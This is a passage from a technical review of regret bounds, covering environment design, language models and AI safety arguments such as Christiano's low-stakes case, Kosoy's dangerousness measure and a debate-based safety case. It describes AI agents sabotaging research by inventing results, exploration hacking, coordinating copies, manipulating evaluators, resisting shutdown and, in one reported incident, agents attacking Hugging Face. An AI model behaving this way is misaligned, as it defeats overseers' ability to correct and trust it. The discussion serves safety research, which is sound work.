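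Estimates that go wrong in this way are common. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026) examines the two most widely used ones. One averages how far the agent did better than it expected, counting worse results as zero. Hard levels score low because the agent mostly does worse than it expected on them. The other, which resembles the practical estimate in the mouse experiments, can identify a hard level only after the agent has made at least one good attempt at it. Both therefore favour levels that the agent already solves often. In one of the paper's examples, a few mazes have a locked door across the only route, and the agent must first fetch a key. The agent may most need to practise these mazes, but they are rare and it seldom solves them by luck.

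Mead and colleagues base their own estimate of regret on the agent's disappointments. Suppose an agent expects a payoff of 0.3 at the start of a maze, reaches a junction from which it expects 0.8, and then turns the wrong way. A better policy could have gone to the junction and earned at least 0.8 from there, so the agent's regret is at least 0.5. This reasoning holds if the environment is deterministic and the agent's expectations are correct. If the agent is too optimistic, an unsolvable maze can seem to have high regret. Mead and colleagues therefore give a score of zero to any level that the agent has never solved. This removes unsolvable mazes, but also solvable ones that the agent has not yet managed to solve.

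They report that the new estimate improves every method they tried. When the estimate was combined with a designer that builds each maze piece by piece as the agent explores it, it helped most in large environments.

Other researchers no longer try to estimate regret. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) scores each level by p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate. This score, called learnability, is highest when the agent succeeds half the time and zero when it always succeeds or always fails. The paper cites earlier work in which the usual estimates of regret correlated poorly with learnability and often led to worse training. A designer that uses learnability gives up the link to minimax regret and also ignores levels the agent has never solved.

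### Regret that no agent can avoid

Exact estimates would not remove every problem, because some regret cannot be reduced. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a T-shaped maze where the agent must turn left or right without seeing which side leads to the goal. It earns 1 if it chooses correctly and −1 otherwise. Guessing earns 0 on average and the best policy for each maze earns 1, so the agent's regret is 1. No policy can have lower regret in both versions of the maze.

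Suppose the designer can also build ordinary mazes, where the agent gets a reward of 0.9 for reaching the goal and nothing otherwise, so its regret is at most 0.9. A designer that maximises regret therefore keeps choosing T-mazes, half with the goal on the left and half on the right, and the agent learns nothing more. An agent that fails every ordinary maze still satisfies minimax regret, although it could learn to solve them all without doing worse in the T-mazes. Beukman and colleagues call this *regret stagnation*.

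It also undermines the guarantee against goal misgeneralisation, whose proof assumes the agent can see the level. When the agent cannot, Abdel Sadek and colleagues have to add a term for the difference between the smallest possible worst-case regret and the smallest possible regret in the levels it will meet. For an agent that will meet only ordinary mazes, these are 1 and 0, so the difference is 1. Under the guarantee, its regret could then be as high as 1 in mazes where the reward is at most 0.9.

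Beukman and colleagues' remedy, ReMiDi, solves a series of games.

1. The designer and the agent train until they reach an equilibrium.
2. The agent's behaviour becomes fixed for every sequence of observations that can occur in the levels the designer chose.
3. The designer loses access to those levels, and the two train again on the rest.
4. They repeat this until the designer has used every level.

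In the example, the agent first learns to guess in T-mazes and then has to learn the ordinary mazes. If an ordinary maze begins exactly like a T-maze, however, the agent must act as it learned to in the T-maze until the observations differ. Beukman and colleagues prove that the final policy still has the smallest possible worst-case regret. With each new game, the worst regret in the levels not yet used falls or stays the same. In experiments with a lot of unavoidable regret, ReMiDi clearly outperformed the standard methods. Beukman and colleagues present it as a proof of concept, since running through every level is infeasible in a large environment.

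Learnability does not solve this problem, because an agent that guesses in a T-maze succeeds half the time, which gives the maze the highest possible learnability score.

### The regret of language models

Language models increasingly make decisions in repeated situations, and researchers have begun to ask whether they keep regret low without special training. *Next-Token Prediction and Regret Minimization* (Mohri, Sanford and colleagues, 2026) describes *Do LLM Agents Have Regret?* (Park and colleagues, 2024) as perhaps the first direct study of this question. *Training with (Swap) Regret Loss in a Single-Layer Self-Attention Model* (July 2026) concludes from experiments up to then that keeping regret low remains an unsolved problem for language models. This may not hold for models released since those experiments.

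A language model also receives the game only as text, and the way the history is written may change how it plays. *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior* (2025) examines this with identical agents that repeatedly choose routes through a network. The agents differ in whether they are shown payoffs or regret from past rounds, and in whether they are shown everyone's past actions or only their own. A regret measurement therefore applies to a model combined with a particular description of the game.

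One can also train a model directly to reduce its regret over whole sequences of rounds, using the *regret loss* that Park and colleagues proposed. They proved that, for one simple class of policies, this leads to follow-the-regularised-leader. The July paper studies models that choose a probability distribution over actions, and adds a loss for swap regret. It identifies solutions at which a model with a single attention layer acts as a learning rule, so that several such models playing each other approach an equilibrium. Much larger models may behave differently, and a low loss on the training sequences does not by itself limit regret against an opponent who looks for other sequences.

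### Predicting an opponent's next move

Language models learn by next-token prediction, which means estimating the probability of each possible next symbol in a text. Mohri and colleagues ask when a model trained this way also has low regret. In their setting, the symbols are an opponent's moves, and an agent uses the model's predictions to choose its own moves.

If the opponent's moves come from the distribution in the training data and the model has learned it perfectly, the agent can play the best response to each prediction, and no fixed action will have a higher expected payoff. This strategy fails against an opponent who chooses moves to cause regret, because the agent does not randomise.

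The agent can avoid this by playing each action with probability proportional to exp(√T × predicted payoff). Suppose it earns a point each time it guesses the next bit correctly, over T = 1,024 rounds. If the model's probability for a 1 is 51%, the agent guesses 1 about 65% of the time.

Whether this gives low regret depends on the model. The *Pólya urn* works. It adds one imaginary occurrence of every symbol to the record and gives each symbol a probability equal to its share of the total. After six 1s and two 0s, for example, the probability that the next symbol is a 1 is 7/10. The agent then behaves much like Hedge, and its regret per round shrinks roughly like (log T)/√T. A model that always gives a 1 a probability of ⅓ does not work, because if every bit is a 1, the agent almost always guesses 0 and its regret is nearly 1 per round.

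### Repairing a predictor

Mohri and colleagues show how to turn any such model into one with low regret while hardly changing its predictions on familiar data.

1. In each round, calculate the regret that an agent would have had so far with the original model, and with the Pólya urn.
2. As long as the original's regret is not much higher, use its prediction.
3. Once it exceeds the urn's regret by a set margin, use the urn for the rest of the game.

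An accurate model rarely has high regret on data from its own distribution, so high regret is evidence that the moves come from a different distribution. The agent then switches to a rule that is safe against any opponent. The margin in round s is roughly √(8(1 + α)(ln T)/s), where a larger α makes a needless switch less likely. This α is unrelated to the share of distinguishing levels. The total variation distance between the repaired model and the original, which is the largest difference in the probability they give to any event, is at most the number of actions divided by T^α.

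With two actions, 1,024 rounds and α = 1, this distance is at most 0.2%. But the margin is large. In the guessing game it exceeds 1 for the first 110 rounds, so the switch cannot happen before then, and it is still about 0.35 in the last round. The protection becomes strong only in much longer games. The method also needs the agent's payoffs to calculate regret, although a version for two symbols does not.

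A model whose context is limited to the last L symbols may be impossible to repair. Two sources can produce the same stretches of L symbols equally often and yet almost always differ in what comes next, so the model cannot distinguish them. For a game twice as long as the context, Mohri and colleagues construct a model such that every other model with the same context length either differs from it by more than 1/24 in total variation distance or can incur a regret of more than 1/24 per round.

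A longer context solves this. If the repaired model's context is Δ symbols longer than the original's, its regret per round can fall to order 1/√Δ, ignoring logarithmic factors. The explicit bound is weaker, at about 0.16 per round for 10,000 extra symbols, a million rounds and α = 1.

### Adding an opponent to the training data

A transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, needs only four extra layers to carry out the repair. Mohri and colleagues also tested whether a transformer learns to do so from data, using a small one and sequences of 1,024 bits. In the original data, each bit was a 1 with probability ⅓ in the first half of the sequence and ⅔ in the second. They then changed the data as follows.

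1. They generated an equal number of sequences from the Pólya urn.
2. They kept only those on which the original model's regret per round exceeded 1.5/√t in some round t.
3. They trained a new model on the original data and on the part of each kept sequence after that round.

If the earlier part were included, the new model would learn to predict the unusual openings themselves, which would spoil its predictions on familiar data.

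On the original data, the retrained model had the same regret as the old one, about −0.16 per round. This is close to the best possible, since a perfect predictor guesses two thirds of the bits correctly and a fixed guess is right only half the time. If the two halves come in reverse order, an agent that relies on a perfect model of the original data is right only a third of the time, and its regret is about 0.17. The retrained model's regret was close to zero or below on this reversed source and on all the other sources in the test.

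The retrained model's probabilities for the next bit differed from the original model's by 0.020 on average. Two models trained on the same original data with different random seeds differed by 0.016, and a model trained only on the urn differed by 0.153. Small differences accumulate over whole sequences, and the estimated total variation distance between the retrained model and the original was 0.76. This is far above what the theorem guarantees for an exact repair, although even the two models with different seeds were 0.42 apart.

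The test covered eight sources of bits, including four whose probabilities drifted up and down. Each source drew its bits independently from probabilities set in advance, so none reacted to the model. The experiment shows that a transformer can learn when to stop relying on its training data, but it does not show how much regret an opponent could cause by searching for the model's mistakes.

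## What a worst-case regret bound offers for AI safety

The case for using regret bounds in AI safety rests on a short argument.

1. Nobody can predict which inputs an AI system will meet, or which objectives people will give it.
2. A worst-case regret bound assumes nothing about how inputs and payoffs are distributed.
3. A system that has such a bound and keeps learning after its release therefore makes only a limited total error.

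The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gave a careful version of this argument in 2021. It applies only where getting a few decisions wrong would not matter much.

### The low-stakes argument

Christiano calls a situation low-stakes if people care only about an AI system's average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the system. The system makes T decisions, and three quantities describe what is at stake.

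- Uₜ(y) is the total utility that people can expect if the system gives output y in decision t and an aligned system, meaning one that does what people want, makes every later decision.
- ρ is the largest difference that the choice of output can make to Uₜ in any single decision.
- k is the retraining delay. Developers can train the system on everything up to decision t before it has to make decision t + k.

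The goal is for total utility to be within order ρk√T of what an aligned system would achieve. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) adopt the same goal in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* and add that it requires a perfect training objective.

The definition of U lets us split a long history into single decisions. Suppose an aligned system would achieve a utility of 100. The AI's first decision lowers the achievable utility to 98, its second changes nothing, and its third and last lowers it to 95. The shortfall of 5 is the sum of the three losses, 2, 0 and 3. If developers could calculate U, they could use these losses to train the system by gradient descent. If the losses were also convex and the aligned comparator were fixed, the proof for gradient descent would give an upper limit on the sum of the losses.

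U also rises with partial progress. If a project needs three correct steps and the system gets all of them wrong, correcting only the first would not save the project. It would still raise U, because U is calculated as if an aligned system took the other two steps.

The table applies the formula to two systems in a firm worth $1 billion. Each system makes 100 million decisions with a retraining delay of 100 decisions, and the formula's unspecified constant is taken to be 1.

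| | Answers customers' questions | Controls the firm's servers |
|---|---|---|
| Largest difference from one decision (ρ) | $1 | $10 million |
| Possible loss before any correction (ρk) | $100 | $1 billion |
| Permitted shortfall (ρk√T) | $1 million | $10 trillion |
| Shortfall relative to the firm's value | 0.1% | 10,000 times |

The first shortfall is negligible, but the second is ten thousand times everything the firm has. A better learning algorithm would not help, because the system could ruin the firm in its first 100 decisions.

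For convex losses, the goal could be tighter. Developers could run k copies of the system that take turns, so that each copy gets feedback on its last decision before making the next. Each copy makes T/k decisions and has regret of order ρ√(T/k), so the total regret is of order ρ√(kT). For the first system, that is $100,000 instead of $1 million. The possible loss before any correction is still ρk.

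The delay includes the time people take to notice a problem. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), OpenAI found only on 20 July 2026 that its own agents had probably carried out the 11–13 July attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A system that makes a million decisions a day would make seven million in a week without correction.

### When single errors are expensive

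Christiano presents low stakes as a part of the alignment problem that researchers can study separately, and does not claim that all real deployments are low-stakes. The assumption requires, for example, that AI systems cannot quickly corrupt their own training or seize resources from people. He describes the harder case as a system whose one failure is to dismantle the mechanism meant to correct it. Since U counts all later consequences, any decision that leads into a trap makes ρ very large, even if nothing seems to go wrong at the time.

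One defence of the assumption is that it concerns the system's surroundings rather than its motives, so developers can try to make it true, for instance by restricting what the system can access. But they still have to know what the system could do with the access it has, which gets harder as systems become more capable. If they overlooked a harmful option, their estimate of ρ would be too low.

Developers could also divide a big task into many small decisions, so that a few errors do no harm. Suppose five copies of a system vote on each decision and each copy is wrong 1% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong about once in 100,000 decisions. If all five misunderstand the same cases, the majority is wrong once in 100 decisions. A regret bound limits the total error but does not prevent errors from coinciding.

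To avoid catastrophes, Christiano hopes to find a model that never fails irreversibly because it stays well away from anything that might be destructive. This requires that such a model is not much harder to find than one that merely does the task, and that developers can train it to keep this distance. One objection is that when a system works on something as large as preventing a nuclear war, avoiding catastrophe depends on all its other reasoning, so the system cannot treat it as a separate, simple task.

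### Errors still to come

A bound on total regret also doesn't determine when the regret will occur. Suppose the bound is √T, so it allows 100 points over 10,000 rounds and 141 over 20,000. If an opponent forces all 100 points during 10,000 rounds of training, at most 41 more can follow in the 10,000 rounds after release. If training produces only 20, up to 121 can follow.

Developers might therefore try to use up all the regret that the bound allows during training. In an exchange about his research agenda, Christiano called this extremely infeasible because developers would have to know the exact bound and find every mistake the model can make. He relies on the average regret instead. If the bound allows 1,000 wrong answers in a row, developers can repeat the task more than 1,000 times, and those repetitions may still be a tiny share of all training.

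This works as long as errors waste only training time. The critic in the exchange replied that the system could incur the remaining regret after release, when human feedback may be far too slow for a fast AI system. Christiano agreed, and pointed out that every machine learning system has this problem. He hoped that developers could eventually limit human input to answering very simple questions, or do without it.

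### Feedback that is wrong, late or under the system's influence

A regret bound applies only to the losses used in training. If evaluators reward the wrong behaviour, an agent with low regret learns that behaviour. Christiano does not regard this as a flaw in his argument, because he wants to isolate the problem of finding a good objective. He imagines a world with so many safeguards that any large change takes thousands of small steps. AI systems could still do enormous harm there if people did not understand the steps.

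Late feedback is a more awkward problem for the argument, because the value of a decision may depend on facts that nobody learns for years, so developers cannot calculate U. Christiano therefore lowers the goal to doing as well as an aligned system in expectation, given what people believe at the time. This is reasonable, but the guarantee no longer covers every possible sequence of outcomes, which was part of the bound's appeal.

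Sparse feedback weakens the guarantee less. If people check a random 1% of decisions and the agent learns only from those, its regret bound becomes about ten times as large. Regret on the checked decisions is of order √(T/100), and multiplying by 100 to cover all T decisions gives 10√T. This assumes the agent cannot tell in advance which decisions people will check.

A system can also lower its recorded loss without improving its work, by persuading its evaluators that a bad answer is good. The low-stakes assumption excludes a rapid takeover of the training process, but not a system that slowly changes what its designers want.

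### What the comparison class contains

Even with correct feedback, an agent with low regret does only about as well as the best policy in its comparison class. Suppose every policy in the class reveals a password when someone asks in a particular unusual way. An agent with no regret may then reveal it every time someone asks that way, even if the agent had worked perfectly for years because nobody had.

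The critic in the same exchange concluded that the class needs a policy that does well on all possible inputs. Christiano disagreed, because the system trains on the inputs it actually receives, so the class only needs a policy that does well on those. He calls a task "not too hard" if the class contains such a policy. The bound has no implications for other inputs.

Regret theory cannot show that one exists. Christiano would rely partly on tests of concrete tasks whose difficulty doesn't grow as systems improve. For the rest, he would argue that a system able to do something highly consequential could also learn the subtasks needed to do it safely. This claim is about how hard safety is compared with capability, so critics could dispute it without questioning any regret theorem.

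### Neural networks without convexity

Christiano acknowledges that gradient descent's √T bound holds only for convex losses, and that a neural network's loss is not a convex function of its weights. Hedge does not need convexity, but it is impractical for large networks. If each possible setting of a network with a billion 16-bit parameters were an expert, ln N would be about 11 billion, and Hedge's bound would fall to 0.01 per round only after about 55 trillion rounds. Hedge would also have to store a separate weight for every expert, which is infeasible with that many experts.

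His reply is heuristic and has three parts.

1. If gradient descent fails to find the best network, this hurts aligned and unaligned systems alike. Developers therefore need low regret only against the best network that training can find.
2. Any satisfactory method of alignment already has to explain why an aligned network is not much harder to find than an unaligned one. That is roughly what a regret bound against the aligned network requires.
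3. The experiments he knew of were broadly consistent with networks having low regret when developers keep retraining them. He was prepared to change his mind if new evidence pointed the other way.

The first part, about competition between systems, gives some reason to think that an aligned system would not fall behind, but people harmed by its errors are no better off because a rival would have made the same errors. The third part relies on data that mostly did not come from an opponent looking for the network's weaknesses. A network can adapt well to ordinary changes and still do badly in the worst case, which the original argument was supposed to cover.

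The aligned comparator may also change during training, but the standard proof keeps it fixed. Christiano considers this less serious. One could compare the system with the single most capable aligned model at the end of training, or use methods that compare it with improved versions of itself.

### Users who cannot be modelled

Kosoy objects to a different kind of bound, for an AI that learns what its user believes and wants. Regret here measures how far the AI falls short by the user's own standards. Such a bound typically assumes that the AI's prior includes an accurate model of the user. If the user is too complex for that, the bound guarantees nothing. The AI may still understand enough to exploit some of the user's beliefs, so it could do catastrophic damage without being able to recognise that it should hold back.

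Robust bandits relax this assumption by leaving parts of the user's behaviour unspecified. Kosoy's other remedy is a second requirement, which should hold even when the AI cannot model the user. Take some event S that the AI can observe, such as the arrival of a better AI. The *dangerousness* of an AI with respect to S is

E[utility of the baseline until S, then the best policy] − E[utility of the AI until S, then the best policy].

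The baseline is a fairly safe way to carry on without the AI's own plans. If the expected utility is 100 with the baseline and 90 with the AI, the dangerousness is 10. If the dangerousness is zero or below, running the AI does not lower expected utility. The switch at S matters because an AI might do no immediate harm yet destroy opportunities that a better successor could have used.

This requirement also limits how the AI can respond when a user who really wants it off tries to shut it down. Doing something irreversible to the user would cause a permanent loss and so count as very dangerous. Resisting without lasting damage would be acceptable only briefly, because the losses add up, so an AI with low dangerousness soon complies.

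Kosoy thinks the requirement may be achievable because an AI can test its predictions of the user without a full model. If it correctly predicts the answers to 1,000 randomly chosen questions, it can be 95% confident that it would get fewer than about 0.3% of such questions wrong. It can then take only actions that these answers show to be safe, and otherwise follow the baseline. One obstacle she sees is that a user might change an answer after hearing a good rebuttal, and no number of tests can prove that such a rebuttal does not exist.

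### An odd comparator with good uses

Regret compares a player who may change strategy at will with an all-knowing player who must make the same move every time. Ben Recht calls this a "weird setup" in *Arbitrary Geometry* (2026), a post on his blog argmin. He doubts that regret against an adversary is useful on its own, but he values the results that follow from it.

One of these is *online-to-batch conversion*, which turns a regret bound that assumes nothing about the data into a standard result of statistical learning theory. If the rounds are independent examples from one fixed distribution, each round is a fair test of the agent's mixture on new data, because the agent chooses the mixture before it sees the example. On average over the game, the agent's mixtures therefore do at most R(T)/T worse on new examples than the best fixed expert. With 10 experts and 10,000 rounds, this is about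 one percentage point.

Recht's second use is stochastic optimisation, where a similar argument shows that gradient descent works on random samples of a problem. The third is repeated zero-sum games, where two players with low regret approach an equilibrium.

The first two uses bring back the assumption that the data come from a stable source, and the third requires an opponent who also follows a low-regret rule. These uses show why mathematicians value regret, but they don't support using it as a guarantee in an unpredictable world.

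A fixed comparator makes more sense in some problems than in others. In the preceding post, Recht discusses assigning patients to treatments, where an experiment can be compared with a policy that gives everyone the better treatment from the start. If one treatment is better for the whole group, there is no reason to want a comparator that switches. Christiano's comparator is also less odd than a fixed move, because it is a model that can respond differently to each input. Recht concludes that regret is not always worth the confusion it causes, but has enough good applications to be worth understanding.

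### A safety case based on debate

Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute have tried to turn the low-stakes argument into a *safety case*, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. Their safety case concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for example by inventing results.

The agent works in an offline data centre for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and sends back something like a research paper. The developers then reset the data centre. They train the agent through debate, in which two AI systems argue about an answer and a judge decides which earns the reward. The judge is a model that imitates human judgement. The developers hope that a debater will point out flaws that people could not have found, so that honesty becomes the best strategy.

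The safety case makes four claims.

1. Training has brought the debaters close to their best possible play.
2. When they play this well, the agent is wrong in at most a share ε′ of cases.
3. The share of errors stays below a somewhat higher limit ε after release, because training continues.
4. The agent cannot cause unacceptable harm with so few errors.

The third claim uses the low-stakes argument. Debate evaluates every action, and the developers retrain the agent every k steps. In a version with continuous losses, Buhl and colleagues put the total shortfall at order

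ρk√T + ρε′T.

The second term covers mistakes that remain even after successful training. Suppose ρ is $1, k is 100 and ε′ is 0.1%. After 100 million decisions, the first term is $1 million and the second is $100,000. They are equal at 10 billion decisions, and after that the second is larger. Regret per decision therefore does not go to zero, however long the agent trains.

For the fourth claim, Buhl and colleagues assume that every error has the worst possible consequences, then ask how many errors sabotage would require. If a run has 10,000 actions and ε is 0.1%, the agent makes ten errors per run on average. Even if sabotage takes 50 errors, this average doesn't rule it out, because over 100 runs the agent could make 1,000 errors in one run and none in the others. Retraining during each run is meant to prevent this, and the resets make it harder for the agent to coordinate across runs.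 Buhl and colleagues note that copies of the same system might coordinate even without communicating.

The first claim has the largest gap. A debater might deliberately avoid some successful strategies so that training never reinforces them, which is called *exploration hacking*. To rule this out, the developers need evidence that strategies the system has not tried would not earn it much more reward. That evidence would partly substitute for the regret bound that nobody can prove for neural networks. One proposed test, which resembles using an opponent who maximises regret, is to stop training one debater and keep training the other against it. If the first debater's reward hardly falls, it was probably not holding back good arguments. Buhl and colleagues say they do not yet know how to obtain a robust guarantee.

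The second claim also has problems. A debater may win with a false argument whose flaw neither side can find in a reasonable time. Buhl and colleagues hope to avoid this with a new form of debate, in which one system breaks its argument into smaller claims and the other assigns a probability to each. Judges may also share systematic biases. In the experiments that Buhl and colleagues cite, debate made judges more accurate when the debaters had information that the judges lacked, but this improvement had not carried over to cases where the debaters had little or no extra information.

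They conclude that the argument is not strong with current techniques. In high-stakes settings, the third and fourth claims fail because even a single error may be unacceptable and retraining comes too late. One of their ideas is to have the system propose many candidate actions and to apply something like online training to these proposals before any of them takes effect. Some mistakes would then occur before they could do much harm.

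### Low regret and world models

Another line of research concerns what an agent must know to have low regret. Hedge competes with a single fixed choice, so it needs only the experts' past totals, but an agent that competes with the best possible plan for each of many goals needs to know much more.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, study agents that pursue a given goal in a Markov decision process. A goal can be a sequence of up to n subgoals or a choice between such sequences. The agent's failure rate is at most δ if its chance of success is always at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. This failure rate is a form of regret measured as a proportion.

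Let P be the true probability that an action in some state leads to a particular next state. Richens and colleagues prove that, from the agent's choices alone, one can calculate an estimate of P that is wrong by at most

√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

The calculation relies on goals that make the agent choose between two incompatible options. Suppose we want to know how often pressing a button opens a door. The agent must press it 100 times and decide at the start whether to aim for at most r openings or for more than r. A competent agent chooses "more than r" when r is small and "at most r" when r is large. The value of r at which its choice changes shows roughly how likely the agent thinks each press is to open the door. Repeating this for every state and action gives a *world model*, which predicts the consequences of actions.

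| True probability | Failure rate (δ) | Number of subgoals (n) | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 101 | 0.075 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 10,001 | 0.007 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 10,001 | 0.022 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 101 | 0.015 |

The third row shows that even an unreliable agent must have an accurate model if it can pursue very long sequences of subgoals. A second theorem shows that an agent that cares only about the immediate result of its next action does not need one, because it can choose perfectly while its choices reveal nothing about the probabilities.

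Richens and colleagues tested the method in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem gave no useful guarantee. The estimates were still accurate on average, and they improved as the agents became able to handle longer goals.

The result could help with safety because several proposals for checking an AI system's plans require an accurate model of its surroundings. People may not have such a model, but they could extract one from the system itself, with a guarantee that improves as the system becomes more capable. The method needs only the system's choices, so it works without access to the system's internal workings.

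Some limits of the theorem matter especially for safety. In the last row of the table, the possible error is larger than the probability, so an agent can meet the standard without knowing about an event that happens once in a hundred attempts. Safety checks are often meant to find rare accidents. The theorem also assumes that the agent sees the full state and that every state remains reachable from every other, so it does not cover environments with traps. And it shows only that the agent's choices contain the information, not that the agent uses it to plan.

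An accurate world model is also useful for any objective, including harmful ones. Richens and colleagues note that someone with such a model can work out a low-regret policy for every well-defined goal without further experience. Low regret across many goals therefore measures general ability. It does not show which goal the agent will pursue when nobody has specified one, or whether a specified goal is safe.

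A related result concerns changes in the agent's surroundings rather than its goal. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) prove that an agent with low regret under a large enough set of such changes must have learned an approximate causal model, which shows what affects what. Handling these changes requires more knowledge than handling new goals. Suppose two instruments in a factory always change together. To plan under normal conditions, an agent only needs to predict their readings. If someone replaces one instrument, the agent also needs to know whether that instrument was controlling the other.

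Together, these results limit what developers can expect from an agent they stop training. If nobody can learn in advance how some part of the world works, no agent can be sure of low regret there on long tasks. Richens and colleagues conclude that an agent would need to do some of its learning online, and that it can do so no faster than it interacts with the world. It then has to learn from its mistakes after release, which is safe only if those mistakes do little harm.
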